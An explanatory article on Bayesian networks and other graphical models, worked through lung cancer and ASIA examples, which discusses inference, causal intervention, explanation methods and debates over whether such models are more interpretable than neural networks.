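# Probabilistic graphical models and interpretability: between symbolic and statistical AI

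## What a probabilistic graphical model is

A probabilistic graphical model is a joint probability distribution over several variables, written as a graph plus local numerical tables or functions. The variables have names and stand for things in the world, such as whether a patient smokes or whether an X-ray comes back positive. A line or arrow marks a direct dependency between two variables, and the tables or functions specify its strength. Engineers and scientists use these models to diagnose faults and diseases, detect credit-card fraud and trace genes through families. A recent tutorial, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Maasch, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2025), describes the theory as a bridge between probability and graph theory.

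These models also come up in a dispute about whether people can understand artificial intelligence. Symbolic AI stores knowledge in statements people can read, while statistical AI fits numbers to data. Some researchers see graphical models as a compromise between the two because they can learn and handle uncertainty, but people can still inspect them. Sceptics reply that a graph is readable mostly because someone chose helpful labels and kept it small. Others think researchers can examine a large neural network after training, so nobody needs to build in the structure beforehand.

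### Rules, statistics and exceptions

Anyone can read a rule in a rule-based program, such as "if a bird is normal, it flies", and dispute or change it. But exceptions are a problem. Darwiche explains in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* that deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that once a conclusion follows from some premises, no further premise can cancel it. People, however, assume that a bird can fly and drop the assumption when they notice a broken wing. A programmer who writes "birds fly" gets a contradiction as soon as there is a bird that cannot, and one who writes "normal birds fly" can conclude nothing about a newly sighted bird, because nothing establishes that it is normal. Probabilities avoid this problem because new evidence can lower a belief. A 99% degree of belief that the bird is normal can drop to 20% when we learn of the broken wing, and the belief that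 it flies drops too.

Statistical learners handle exceptions well, but their fitted numbers are often hard to relate to what a doctor or an engineer knows. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) illustrates a practical problem as well, using two strongly anti-correlated inputs. The correlation doesn't harm a standard predictor when both inputs are measured, but when one is missing, most such predictors become inaccurate because they don't represent how the inputs depend on each other.

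### A network with five variables

A small example in *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (Korb and Nicholson, 2010), about diagnosing lung cancer, shows how a graphical model deals with both problems. In the version on lecture slides from Princeton University, a patient has dyspnoea (shortness of breath) and fears lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution are risk factors, and an X-ray may show formations in the lungs. The numbers below follow *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025), which calls the example a toy scenario, and should not be taken as epidemiological data.

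The five variables are Pollution, Smoker, Cancer, X-ray and Dyspnoea, each with two possible values. Arrows run from Pollution and Smoker to Cancer, and from Cancer to X-ray and Dyspnoea. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head, so Cancer has two parents, X-ray and Dyspnoea have one each, and Pollution and Smoker have none. No route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, so this is a directed acyclic graph. A Bayesian network is a graphical model with a directed acyclic graph and one conditional distribution for each variable given its parents.

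Where the variables take a handful of values, that distribution is usually a conditional probability table, which gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Here are all five tables together:

| Variable and value | Parents' values | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution is high | no parents | 0.10 |
| Patient smokes | no parents | 0.30 |
| Cancer is present | high pollution, smoker | 0.05 |
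| Cancer is present | high pollution, non-smoker | 0.02 |
| Cancer is present | low pollution, smoker | 0.03 |
| Cancer is present | low pollution, non-smoker | 0.001 |
| X-ray is positive | cancer | 0.90 |
| X-ray is positive | no cancer | 0.20 |
| Dyspnoea is present | cancer | 0.65 |
| Dyspnoea is present | no cancer | 0.30 |

The probability of the opposite value is one minus the figure shown. Each row can be read as an ordinary sentence that a lung specialist could dispute, such as "a fifth of patients without cancer have a positive X-ray."

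### Factorisation and conditional independence

To find the probability of a complete description of a patient, one multiplies a single entry from each table. Take a smoker in a low-pollution area who has cancer, a positive X-ray and dyspnoea. The product is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 0.0047, which amounts to 47 patients in 10,000. The general rule, for variables X₁ to Xₙ, is the factorisation

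P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

where the vertical bar means "given". For the lung cancer network this becomes

P(Pollution) × P(Smoker) × P(Cancer | Pollution, Smoker) × P(X-ray | Cancer) × P(Dyspnoea | Cancer).

The chain rule of probability lets us write any joint distribution as a product by putting the variables in some order and multiplying the probability of each one given all those before it. A Bayesian network drops most of the earlier variables from each condition, keeping only the parents. Conditional independence justifies this omission, because it means that two variables carry no information about each other once a third is known. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell* (Koller, Friedman and colleagues, 2007) defines X and Y as conditionally independent given Z if P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for all values of the three.

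X-ray and Dyspnoea are independent once the cancer status is known. While it is unknown, a positive X-ray raises the probability of dyspnoea from 30.4% to 31.8%, because it makes cancer somewhat more likely. Among patients known to have cancer, the probability of dyspnoea is 65% whatever the X-ray shows. In any Bayesian network, a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its parents. Koller and colleagues set out theorems showing that this property is equivalent to the factorisation, so the graph and the formula express the same assumptions.

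The missing arrows therefore matter at least as much as the ones drawn. As Heckerman points out, the lack of an arrow encodes an independence. The lung cancer graph has no arrow from Smoker to Dyspnoea, which means that smoking can affect breathlessness only through cancer. That is medically wrong, because smoking also causes bronchitis, which can cause breathlessness. A larger textbook network, ASIA, includes bronchitis as a variable. A doctor could spot the omission in the small graph without calculating anything, and could fix it by adding a variable and a few table rows. But the doctor would have to know that a missing arrow is an assumption, because the drawing doesn't mark it as one.

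### Ten numbers instead of thirty-one

Five two-valued variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of values. Specifying an unrestricted joint distribution over them takes 31 probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one and the last follows from the rest. Specifying the Bayesian network takes only 10: one each for Pollution and Smoker, four for Cancer, and two each for X-ray and Dyspnoea. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of reference networks, lists the same count for this example.

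The reduction is much larger with more variables. ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, has 37 variables and 509 parameters. Even if each variable had only two values, an unrestricted distribution over them would need about 137 billion parameters. Nobody could write out that many, let alone check them.

This compactness depends on small tables, however. A variable with k two-valued parents needs a table with 2ᵏ rows, so ten parents require 1,024 rows, and variables with more values make the tables larger still. MILDEW, another network in the bnlearn collection, would look about as complicated as ALARM when drawn, with 35 variables and the same number of arrows (46), but it has 540,150 parameters.

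### What an arrow means

The arrow from Smoker to Cancer in this network is meant to show that smoking causes cancer, but the mathematics does not require arrows to be causal. A two-variable network with an arrow from Smoker to Cancer can represent exactly the same joint distributions as one with the arrow reversed, because P(Smoker) × P(Cancer | Smoker) equals P(Cancer) × P(Smoker | Cancer). Babakov and colleagues note that in many networks learned from data, an arrow indicates conditional dependence but not necessarily a causal link. Whether an arrow is causal matters when someone wants to predict the effect of an intervention, such as a campaign that gets people to stop smoking.

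Causal direction is useful even to a modeller who cares only about compactness. If the lung cancer network is built in the order X-ray, Dyspnoea, Smoker, Pollution, Cancer, and each variable is given whatever earlier variables it depends on, every variable needs all its predecessors as parents. The tables then hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, and the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it shows no independences, even though the distribution is the same. Heckerman demonstrates the same problem with a five-variable model of credit-card fraud. He recommends drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, since people can often identify these relationships readily and the resulting network is almost always valid. Darwiche also treats causation as a valuable guide for the builder, though it is not part of the formal definition of a Bayesian network.

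### Where the graph and the numbers come from

Darwiche distinguishes three ways to build a network. A modeller can write down what an expert knows, derive the network automatically from a formal description such as the design of an electronic system, or learn the graph, the probabilities or both from data. Networks built from expert knowledge or formal designs tend to be much larger than learned ones, and they contain more probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A newer option is to ask a large language model to propose the structure. Babakov's *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks Construction and Explanation using Natural Language* describes a benchmark for testing networks built this way.

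The same table can also combine expert opinion with data. One method Heckerman describes treats the expert's estimate as a number of imaginary cases. If the estimate counts as A cases, of which a had the outcome, and the data add N real cases, of which h had it, the updated probability is (a + h) / (A + N). Suppose a specialist is as confident in the 5% figure for smokers in highly polluted areas as if it came from 100 patients. A clinic then records 40 such patients, 6 of them with cancer. The new entry is (5 + 6) / (100 + 40), or about 7.9%, which lies between the specialist's 5% and the clinic's 15%. Anyone who thinks the specialist is overconfident can lower the 100 and recompute.

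Where a probability comes from affects what it means. Heckerman treats the probabilities in a network built from prior knowledge alone as a person's degrees of belief, and those in a network learned from data as estimates of physical frequencies. Both kinds look the same in a table and follow the same laws of probability.

### Models without arrows

Some dependencies have no natural direction. A Markov random field, or Markov network, is a graphical model that uses plain lines instead of arrows. Koller and colleagues give the example of four people who may have tuberculosis, with a line between any two who have been in contact. Instead of conditional probabilities, the model has factors, functions that assign a non-negative weight to each combination of values. Each person contributes a weight of 100 if uninfected and 0.2 if infected. Each pair of contacts contributes 2 if both are uninfected,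 1 if both are infected and 0.5 if they differ. The probability of an outcome is the product of all its weights divided by Z, the sum of these products over all possible outcomes.

Such weights are harder to interpret than the rows of a conditional probability table. Koller and colleagues warn that they are neither probabilities nor conditional probabilities, so the 100 has meaning only relative to the other weights. As *Tensor Logic* (2025) states, a Bayesian network is the special case in which every factor is the conditional probability of a variable given its parents and Z equals 1.

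A factor graph represents each factor as a second kind of node, with a line to each variable the factor depends on. It therefore shows whether three variables share one three-way factor or have three separate pairwise ones. The graph of a Markov random field looks the same in both cases, with lines between all three variables.

### Opaque learners and interpretability

Suppose a hospital wants only the probability of cancer given the other four variables. It could train a small neural network with four inputs, eight intermediate units and one output, which has 49 adjustable numbers. With enough patient records, this network might give nearly the same probabilities as the Bayesian network. But none of the 49 numbers corresponds to the false-positive rate of the X-ray, so a radiologist who knew that the true rate was 10% would have no particular number to change. A model like this, whose fitted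 parameters have no meaning assigned by its designers, is called an opaque learner. This network also computes only the probability of cancer, and only when all four other variables are known. The Bayesian network defines a joint distribution, so its ten numbers can also be used to calculate the probability that a smoker will have a positive X-ray, or the probability of cancer when no X-ray is available. This kind of calculation is called inference.

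The two kinds of model overlap. Heckerman observes that a Bayesian network is in effect a collection of probabilistic predictors, one for each variable, and that any of them can be a neural network. The graph over the named variables would then still be readable, but the local distributions would be opaque. Maasch and colleagues end their tutorial with the variational autoencoder, a deep neural model that is also a graphical model. It has latent variables, which are never observed directly.

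Interpretability is how well a person can understand what a model represents and why it gives its outputs. Understanding one does not guarantee understanding the other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that graphical models make conditional independence assumptions explicit and "can make complex models more comprehensible", which mainly concerns what the model represents. *Explaining Bayesian networks a use case in endometrial cancer* (2024) classes Bayesian networks as interpretable, "white-box" models, but reports that clinicians often have trouble understanding their predictions. A clinician may agree with all ten rows of the lung cancer tables and still find it hard to see how they combine into the probability for one patient.

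## The case that a graphical model is transparent by construction

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to bring Bayesian networks into AI, proposed a way of updating them that he thought would let people follow how a network's tables combine into a result. His method, described in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986), passes numbers only between neighbouring variables. Because neighbours are related in meaning, he expected people to find each step easy to interpret and to trust the final result more. He called this way of revising beliefs "transparent". His textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) treated probability as a general language for reasoning with partial belief.

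Other writers took up the idea because they worried about machines whose decisions nobody could check. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to screen mortgage applications. The algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. They argue that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. They consider decision trees and Bayesian networks "much more transparent to programmer inspection", citing a statistics textbook for the comparison. With one of these, an auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on whether applicants once lived in poor areas.

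Luke Muehlhauser quoted this passage in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He was summarising what he called a "common view" of transparency and reliability. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but people who can see inside it can check it in more ways. However, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Logic-based systems tend to be easier to inspect than statistical ones, though there are exceptions, including Bayesian networks.

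A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Transparency in safety-critical systems* gave an example of what outside testing can miss. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, will probably look fast on a thousand large random lists, but someone who reads the code can construct a rare list that makes it extremely slow and use it to attack the system. The same reasoning applies to a network's tables. Only 7% of patients in the lung cancer example are non-smokers in highly polluted areas, so a small test might include very few of them, but a doctor can read their 2% cancer rate in the table and question it.

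Muehlhauser presented the common view to raise doubts about it. He asked whether a system's transparency comes from the system itself or from a good user interface, and whether it lasts as the system grows. He wrote that 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but that this could change at 100,000 of each. We can at least ask the network "what it believes about X", which isn't always possible with the rules. He also conceded that a network with hundreds of variables unrelated to human concepts may be no clearer than a large neural network.

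### Reading independences from the graph

Even without numbers, a graph encodes claims about the world that a specialist can dispute. Readers can find these claims by checking whether two arrows that meet at a variable form a chain, a fork or a collider. The lung cancer network contains all three.

| Pattern | Example | Cancer status unknown | Cancer status known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Smoker → Cancer → X-ray | Smoker and X-ray are dependent | Independent |
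| Fork | X-ray ← Cancer → Dyspnoea | X-ray and Dyspnoea are dependent | Independent |
| Collider | Pollution → Cancer ← Smoker | Pollution and Smoker are independent | Dependent |

In the chain, smokers have a positive X-ray 22.2% of the time and non-smokers 20.2%, because smokers are more likely to have cancer. Among patients known to have cancer, the figure is 90% for both groups. The fork linking the X-ray and dyspnoea behaves the same way.

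The collider reverses the pattern. In the whole population, 10% of both smokers and non-smokers live with high pollution. Among cancer patients, the figures are 16% of smokers and 69% of non-smokers. Pollution is the only other cause of cancer in the model, so it is a more likely explanation when the patient doesn't smoke. A researcher who only had records from a cancer ward could therefore wrongly conclude that smokers tend to avoid polluted areas. Arora and Hazan's Princeton lecture slides, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Part 2* (2016), illustrate the same effect with a university that admits students who are either brainy or sporty. Among admitted students, the brainy ones are less likely to be sporty, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants.

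Evidence about a consequence of the collider also creates a dependence. A positive X-ray suggests cancer, so it links Pollution and Smoker too. Given a positive X-ray, the probability that the patient smokes is 32.06% if pollution is low and 32.00% if it is high. The graph shows that a dependence is possible, but one needs the probability tables to see how weak it is.

In a larger network, many paths may connect two variables, and a path may run against the arrows as well as along them. The general test checks whether each path is blocked. An observed variable blocks a path if it is the middle of a chain or a fork on that path. A collider blocks a path unless the observed variables include the collider or something downstream of it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the observed variables. Pearl set out this test, now known as d-separation, in 1986. The "d"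 stands for "directional".

If the test separates two variables, they are independent whatever numbers the tables contain, but it can also leave independent variables connected. For example, if the X-ray came back positive for 20% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without, it would carry no information about cancer, but the graph would still have an arrow between them.

Pearl saw it as an advantage that the independences did not depend on the numbers. He observed that people hesitate to estimate a probability but can usually say easily whether one thing bears on another. An expert who draws the graph therefore builds the judgements that people make best into the model, and they remain there "no matter how carelessly the numbers are assigned". Pearl presented his claim about what people find easy as an observation of everyday judgement, not as an experimental result.

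The test could be useful to an auditor in the mortgage example. Suppose that race influences where people have lived, and that the algorithm bases its decision on those addresses. The variables then form a chain, Race → Address → Decision. The decision is independent of race once the address is known, which is the bank's defence, but depends on race when the address is left out, which is what the approval statistics show. The graph makes it easy to see why both are true. But the bank deliberately withheld race from its algorithm, so a Bayesian network trained on the same data would have no variable for race, and the auditor would have to add one.

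### Asking about any variable

Muehlhauser's remark about asking a network what it believes refers to inference, which works for any variable and any evidence. In the lung cancer network, a doctor can ask about any of the five variables. Each of the other four can be unknown or take one of two values, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible states of evidence for each variable and 405 questions in total. Ten numbers are enough to answer all of them. The small neural network described earlier, which predicts cancer from the other four variables, answers 16 of these questions.

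One method for answering them is variable elimination. It removes the variables that are neither observed nor asked about, one at a time, by summing over their values. Suppose a doctor wants the probability of cancer after a positive X-ray:

1. Keep only the X-ray entries that match the evidence. A positive result has probability 0.90 with cancer and 0.20 without.
2. Eliminate Dyspnoea. Nobody has observed it, and the probabilities of having it and not having it sum to 1 in either case, so it drops out of the calculation.
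3. Eliminate Pollution by averaging over its two values. For smokers, the probability of cancer is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.032. For non-smokers, it is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0029.
4. Eliminate Smoker in the same way: 0.30 × 0.032 + 0.70 × 0.0029 = 0.01163. This is the probability of cancer before the X-ray, about 1.2%. The probability of no cancer is 0.98837.
5. Multiply by the X-ray entries. Cancer with a positive X-ray has probability 0.01163 × 0.90 = 0.01047, and a positive X-ray without cancer has probability 0.98837 × 0.20 = 0.19767.
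6. Divide the cancer figure by the sum of the two: 0.01047 / 0.20814 = 0.0503.

A positive X-ray therefore raises the probability of cancer from about 1.2% to about 5.0%. This increase is much smaller than many people would expect from a test that detects 90% of cancers. It is small because, as the fifth step shows, about 105 of 10,000 patients have cancer and a positive X-ray, while nearly 2,000 have a positive X-ray and no cancer. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, a chapter of Pearl's later book *Causality*, contains a more extreme case. An alarm detects 95% of burglaries and has a 1% chance of going off without one, but only one house in 10,000 is burgled on a given night. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is still below 1%.

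A doctor can also interpret the intermediate results. The third step produces the cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers, 3.2% and 0.29%, which a specialist could compare with published figures. But a list of correct sums is a poor explanation for a busy clinician, and researchers have developed separate algorithms for turning such calculations into explanations. The order of elimination affects the amount of work but not the answer. For example, eliminating Cancer first when computing the probability that a patient smokes would create a table over all four remaining variables. In a large network, such tables can become too big to compute.

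The LessWrong commenters disagreed about how much these queries achieve. One objected that asking about X assumes that some variable in the network corresponds exactly to what we mean by X, and that we know which one. Another replied that a network can also answer many questions that match no single variable, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but the questioner still has to know what A and B stand for. In the lung cancer network, a doctor supplied those meanings at the start. The network also has no probability for tuberculosis or bronchitis, because nobody included them.

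### Reasoning in both directions

Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook article that dates from 2000, consider it perhaps the most important feature of these networks that they represent the world directly, rather than a process of reasoning. The arrows follow causes, but evidence can travel either way along them. The tables that predict a positive X-ray for 22.2% of smokers also allow a doctor to work backwards from a diagnosis. Given cancer, the probability that the patient smokes is

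P(Smoker | Cancer) = (0.30 × 0.032) / 0.01163 = 0.0096 / 0.01163 ≈ 0.83

compared with 0.30 for patients in general.

Rule-based medical programs often stored the backward step directly, as a rule from symptom to disease. Pearl argued in 1986 that rules in the causal direction, from disease to symptom, are more stable. In the X-ray example, the 90% detection rate and 20% false-positive rate describe the test, but the 5% chance of cancer after a positive result also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, a positive X-ray would mean a 33% chance. A rule giving 5% would be wrong there, while the X-ray table could stay the same.

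Now suppose the doctor learns that the cancer patient lives in a highly polluted area. Pollution accounts for some of the reason to suspect smoking:

P(Smoker | Cancer, high pollution) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.029 ≈ 0.52

The probability of smoking falls from 83% to 52%, even though there is no new direct evidence about the patient's habits. This is called explaining away, where learning that one cause of an observed effect is present lowers the probability of another cause. Smoking is still more probable than in the general population, where the figure is 30%. If pollution turns out to be low instead, the probability of smoking rises to 93%.

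Simple rules handle this badly. One rule might state that high pollution makes cancer more likely, and another that cancer makes smoking more likely. Both are correct, but chaining them implies that high pollution makes smoking more likely. The two are independent in the general population, and among cancer patients high pollution makes smoking less likely. Someone would have to write an exception for every such combination. In the Bayesian network, the right answer follows from the collider and the table for Cancer.

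The collider makes the two causes dependent, but the table determines whether one explains away the other. Suppose pollution and smoking were far more dangerous together, so that over 60% of smokers in polluted areas had cancer while the other three rows stayed the same. Learning that pollution was high would then make it more likely that a cancer patient smoked. A doctor who looked only at the graph could not tell these two cases apart.

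Pearl and Russell claimed that explaining away is especially difficult to model "in any natural way" in rule-based systems and neural networks. The qualifier matters for neural networks, because one trained to predict smoking from cancer and pollution could learn to output 83% when pollution is unknown and 52% when it is high, given enough examples of both cases. It would be learning the pattern for that one question, whereas in the Bayesian network the pattern follows from tables that somebody wrote for other reasons.

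### Observing and intervening

A doctor who notices that a patient isn't short of breath learns something about the chance of cancer, but learns nothing about it by giving the patient a drug that stops breathlessness. Heckerman lists the ability to predict the consequences of intervention among the advantages of Bayesian networks, but this requires assuming that the arrows are causal, which the calculations so far did not.

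Under that assumption, setting a variable from outside means deleting the arrows into it, fixing its value and leaving all the other tables unchanged. Pearl (2011) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia article he wrote in 1997. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on cannot infer anything about the season from doing so. Pearl writes the action as do(Sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from the observation.

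In the lung cancer network, observing cancer raises the probability of smoking from 30% to 83%. Setting Cancer to "present" by intervention, which no doctor would do to a patient, removes the arrows from Pollution and Smoker. The distribution over the other four variables becomes

P(Pollution) × P(Smoker) × P(X-ray | Cancer present) × P(Dyspnoea | Cancer present).

The probability of smoking stays at 30%, because giving someone a tumour does not change whether they smoke. The probabilities of cancer's effects do change, to 90% for a positive X-ray and 65% for dyspnoea, the same as if the doctor had observed the cancer.

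The breathlessness drug is a more realistic case. If a patient has no dyspnoea and nobody has intervened, the probability of cancer is

(0.01163 × 0.35) / (0.01163 × 0.35 + 0.98837 × 0.70) ≈ 0.006

or about half the original 1.2%. If every patient takes the drug beforehand, the absence of dyspnoea carries no information and the probability remains 1.2%. A program that treated the second situation like the first would falsely reassure everyone who took the drug.

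A variable with no parents has no incoming arrows to delete, so observing it and setting it give the same result. In this network, the cancer rate among people who don't smoke is 0.29%, and so is the predicted rate if a campaign got everyone to stop. This agreement depends on the graph. If people in some dangerous occupation smoked more than others, part of the difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers would be due to their work, and the campaign would achieve less than the network predicts.

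The tables cannot show whether the causal assumption is right, since they can fit the data equally well with an arrow reversed. In Pearl and Russell's example, a network with an arrow from Fire to Smoke correctly predicts the effects of interventions, but with the arrow reversed it would predict that making smoke starts a fire. The arrows therefore have to come from experiments, knowledge of how the world works, or additional assumptions about the data.

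Some causal questions can't be answered with a graphical model even when every arrow is right. One example in the Princeton slides is the chance that air pollution caused a diagnosed cancer. This is easy to confuse with the probability that a cancer patient was exposed to high pollution, which is simple to compute and comes to about 25%. According to the table, 50 of every 1,000 smokers in highly polluted areas have cancer, and 30 would have had it in cleaner air. If those 30 are all among the 50, pollution made the difference for the other 20, or 40% of the cases. But if pollution protects some people and harms others, the two groups might not overlap, and pollution could account for all 50. Pearl and Russell explain that such questions about what would have happened need a more detailed model, with a function for each variable that specifies how its parents and unobserved factors together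 determine its value.

### Changing one table

A radiologist who knows that the X-ray's false-positive rate is 10% can find the 20% figure in the lung cancer network and correct it. The probability of cancer after a positive X-ray then rises from 5.0% to 9.6%. The network's other nine numbers stay the same, and so does every probability that doesn't involve the X-ray, such as the rate of cancer among smokers.

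Such corrections can't make the model inconsistent, because any entry in a conditional probability table can take any value from 0 to 1 and the tables together will still define a valid joint distribution. Other ways of specifying probabilities lack this property. In Pearl's example, an expert specifies how each pair among three variables is distributed, and normally no single joint distribution agrees with all three tables. The tables in a Markov random field can't conflict, but all the weights share one normalising constant, so changing a weight in one part of the graph can alter probabilities throughout it.

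Some corrections involve the graph as well. In the encyclopedia article, Pearl represents a policy of turning the sprinkler off when it rains by adding an arrow from Rain to Sprinkler and revising the sprinkler's table. He thinks this flexibility is why a planning agent can deal with a new situation at once, without retraining. A health authority could do the same with the lung cancer network. Suppose it plans a campaign that will halve smoking in highly polluted areas, from 30% to 15%. It would add an arrow from Pollution to Smoker, replace the single smoking rate with one for each level of pollution, and recompute. The cancer rate falls only slightly, from 116 to 112 patients per 10,000, because only a tenth of the population lives in those areas.

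A set of tables can be valid and still be inaccurate. With the old false-positive rate, the network predicts that 20.8% of all X-rays will be positive, and with the new rate it predicts 10.9%. If a fifth of the clinic's X-rays continue to come back positive, then either the radiologist is mistaken or another table is wrong too, perhaps because cancer is more common at this clinic than in the model. Similarly, when a program has estimated several tables together from incomplete records, each estimate may partly compensate for errors in the others, so correcting one by hand can make the predictions worse until someone re-estimates the rest.

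### How an ordinary classifier compares

A classifier takes some inputs and returns the probability of one outcome. The classifier in the table below predicts cancer from the other four variables.

| Ability | Does the classifier have it? |
|---|---|
| Reading independences | Partly: an input that never affects the output adds nothing about cancer once the others are known |
| Answering any query | No: it predicts cancer only, and usually needs every input |
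| Reasoning in both directions and explaining away | Partly: it can reason from symptoms to cancer, and from rival causes if they are among its inputs |
| Separating observation from intervention | No: someone has to supply the causal knowledge |
| Correcting one part | Depends on the type of classifier |

A hospital could fill some of these gaps by training a separate classifier for each question, but the classifiers could contradict each other. The probability of a positive X-ray times the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray must equal the probability of cancer times the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer. Four separately trained models are not guaranteed to satisfy this equality. In the Bayesian network, both products are 0.0105 because they come from the same joint distribution.

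A Bayesian network can distinguish observing from intervening only if its arrows are causal. A network fitted purely for prediction is no better than a classifier at forecasting the effect of a drug, and its graph may be more misleading, since people tend to read arrows as causes.

Correcting one part of a Bayesian network is easier than correcting one part of other classifiers, but the difference is much larger for neural networks than for classifiers in general. Logistic regression is a classifier that adds up a weight for each input and converts the total into a probability. With an extra term for the combination of smoking and pollution, it can match the Bayesian network's predictions of cancer exactly. The X-ray's weight is then 3.58, the natural logarithm of 36, which can be calculated from the detection and false-positive rates. To lower the false-positive rate to 10%, a radiologist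 would need to raise this weight to 4.39 and reduce the constant term by 0.12. The Bayesian network would need only one number changed, and neither of these two is a rate that a radiologist would recognise. But the radiologist could still make the correction without refitting the rest of the model, which no one could do with the 49 numbers of the small neural network.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's auditor could also test an opaque classifier by submitting the same application with different addresses and comparing the decisions. This would show whether address matters for those applications, but not why it matters or how it is related to race, and the bank would have no single entry to correct.

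## How a network's reasoning is turned into an explanation

ASIA, the textbook network that includes bronchitis among the causes of breathlessness, gives a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis a 53% chance of lung cancer. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published the network in 1988. It has eight variables:

| Variable and value | Parents' values | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recent visit to Asia | no parents | 0.01 |
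| Patient smokes | no parents | 0.50 |
| Tuberculosis is present | visit; no visit | 0.05; 0.01 |
| Lung cancer is present | smoker; non-smoker | 0.10; 0.01 |
| Bronchitis is present | smoker; non-smoker | 0.60; 0.30 |
| Tuberculosis or cancer is true | at least one disease; neither | 1; 0 |
| X-ray is abnormal | tuberculosis or cancer; neither | 0.98; 0.05 |
| Dyspnoea is present | bronchitis and tuberculosis or cancer | 0.90 |
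| Dyspnoea is present | tuberculosis or cancer only | 0.70 |
| Dyspnoea is present | bronchitis only | 0.80 |
| Dyspnoea is present | none of these | 0.10 |

Before any tests, the probability of lung cancer is 5.5%. An abnormal X-ray raises it to 48.9%, and ruling out tuberculosis then raises it to 53.3%. But if nobody has taken an X-ray, ruling out tuberculosis leaves the probability at 5.5%. This is the collider pattern again, in which ruling out one disease changes the probability of the other only when there is an abnormal X-ray to explain. If a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis is also short of breath, the probability of lung cancer rises to 69%. Shortness of breath affects Lung cancer by two routes, one through Tuberculosis or cancer and the other through Bronchitis and Smoking.

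The graph shows the routes evidence can take but not how much each contributes, and it can mislead people about the direction of reasoning. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020) points out that readers may find the two-way flow of evidence and the changing dependences counter-intuitive. Chains of reasoning can also be so long that it is unclear which parts belong in an explanation.

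Older rule-based programs could explain their reasoning more easily. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could show how it reached a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. Bayesian networks follow probability theory instead of imitating an expert's reasoning. Lacave and Díez conclude in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002) that this makes their inferences harder to explain, and explanation more necessary.

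### Four things to explain

Lacave and Díez distinguish three objects of explanation. Explaining the model means describing the knowledge in its graph and tables. One early program did this with sentences such as "Cold very commonly (p=0.9) causes sneezing." Explaining the reasoning means showing how the network reached a result, or why it did not reach one that the user expected. Explaining the evidence means finding values of the unobserved variables that would account for the observations. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds a fourth, decisions.

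| Object | Question a doctor might ask about ASIA |
|---|---|
| Model | How strongly does smoking affect bronchitis? |
| Reasoning | Why did the probability of lung cancer rise to 53%? |
| Evidence | Which combination of conditions best accounts for this X-ray? |
| Decision | Do we know enough to act, or should we order another test? |

One technique for explaining decisions is the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same if the missing information were known. In Derks and de Waal's example, a doctor knows that a patient has tuberculosis or cancer and will treat the patient as a smoker if the probability of smoking exceeds 55%. That probability is currently 84%, but the patient may not have mentioned a trip to Asia, which would make tuberculosis more likely and smoking less likely. The probability of smoking is 71% if the patient took the trip and 85% if not.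 Both exceed 55%, so the doctor doesn't need to ask about travel before making this decision.

### The most probable explanation

The oldest technique for explaining evidence is to find the most probable explanation, the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. For a patient with dyspnoea, the ASIA network's most probable explanation is that the patient smokes, has bronchitis but not tuberculosis or lung cancer, has not visited Asia and would have a normal X-ray. Derks and de Waal note that the travel history and the X-ray seem irrelevant to the breathlessness, and that this problem could be worse in larger networks.

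A more serious problem is that the most probable complete explanation can contain parts that are probably false. Given only an abnormal X-ray, the most probable explanation is a breathless smoker with lung cancer and bronchitis. This combination has a probability of 24%. The overall probability of lung cancer is 48.9%, so a doctor who took the explanation as a diagnosis would tell the patient they have a disease they probably don't have. The explanation ranks first because the probability of not having cancer is split among many combinations of smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness. Lacave and Díez add that methods of this kind report the most probable combination without justifying why it is more probable than the others.

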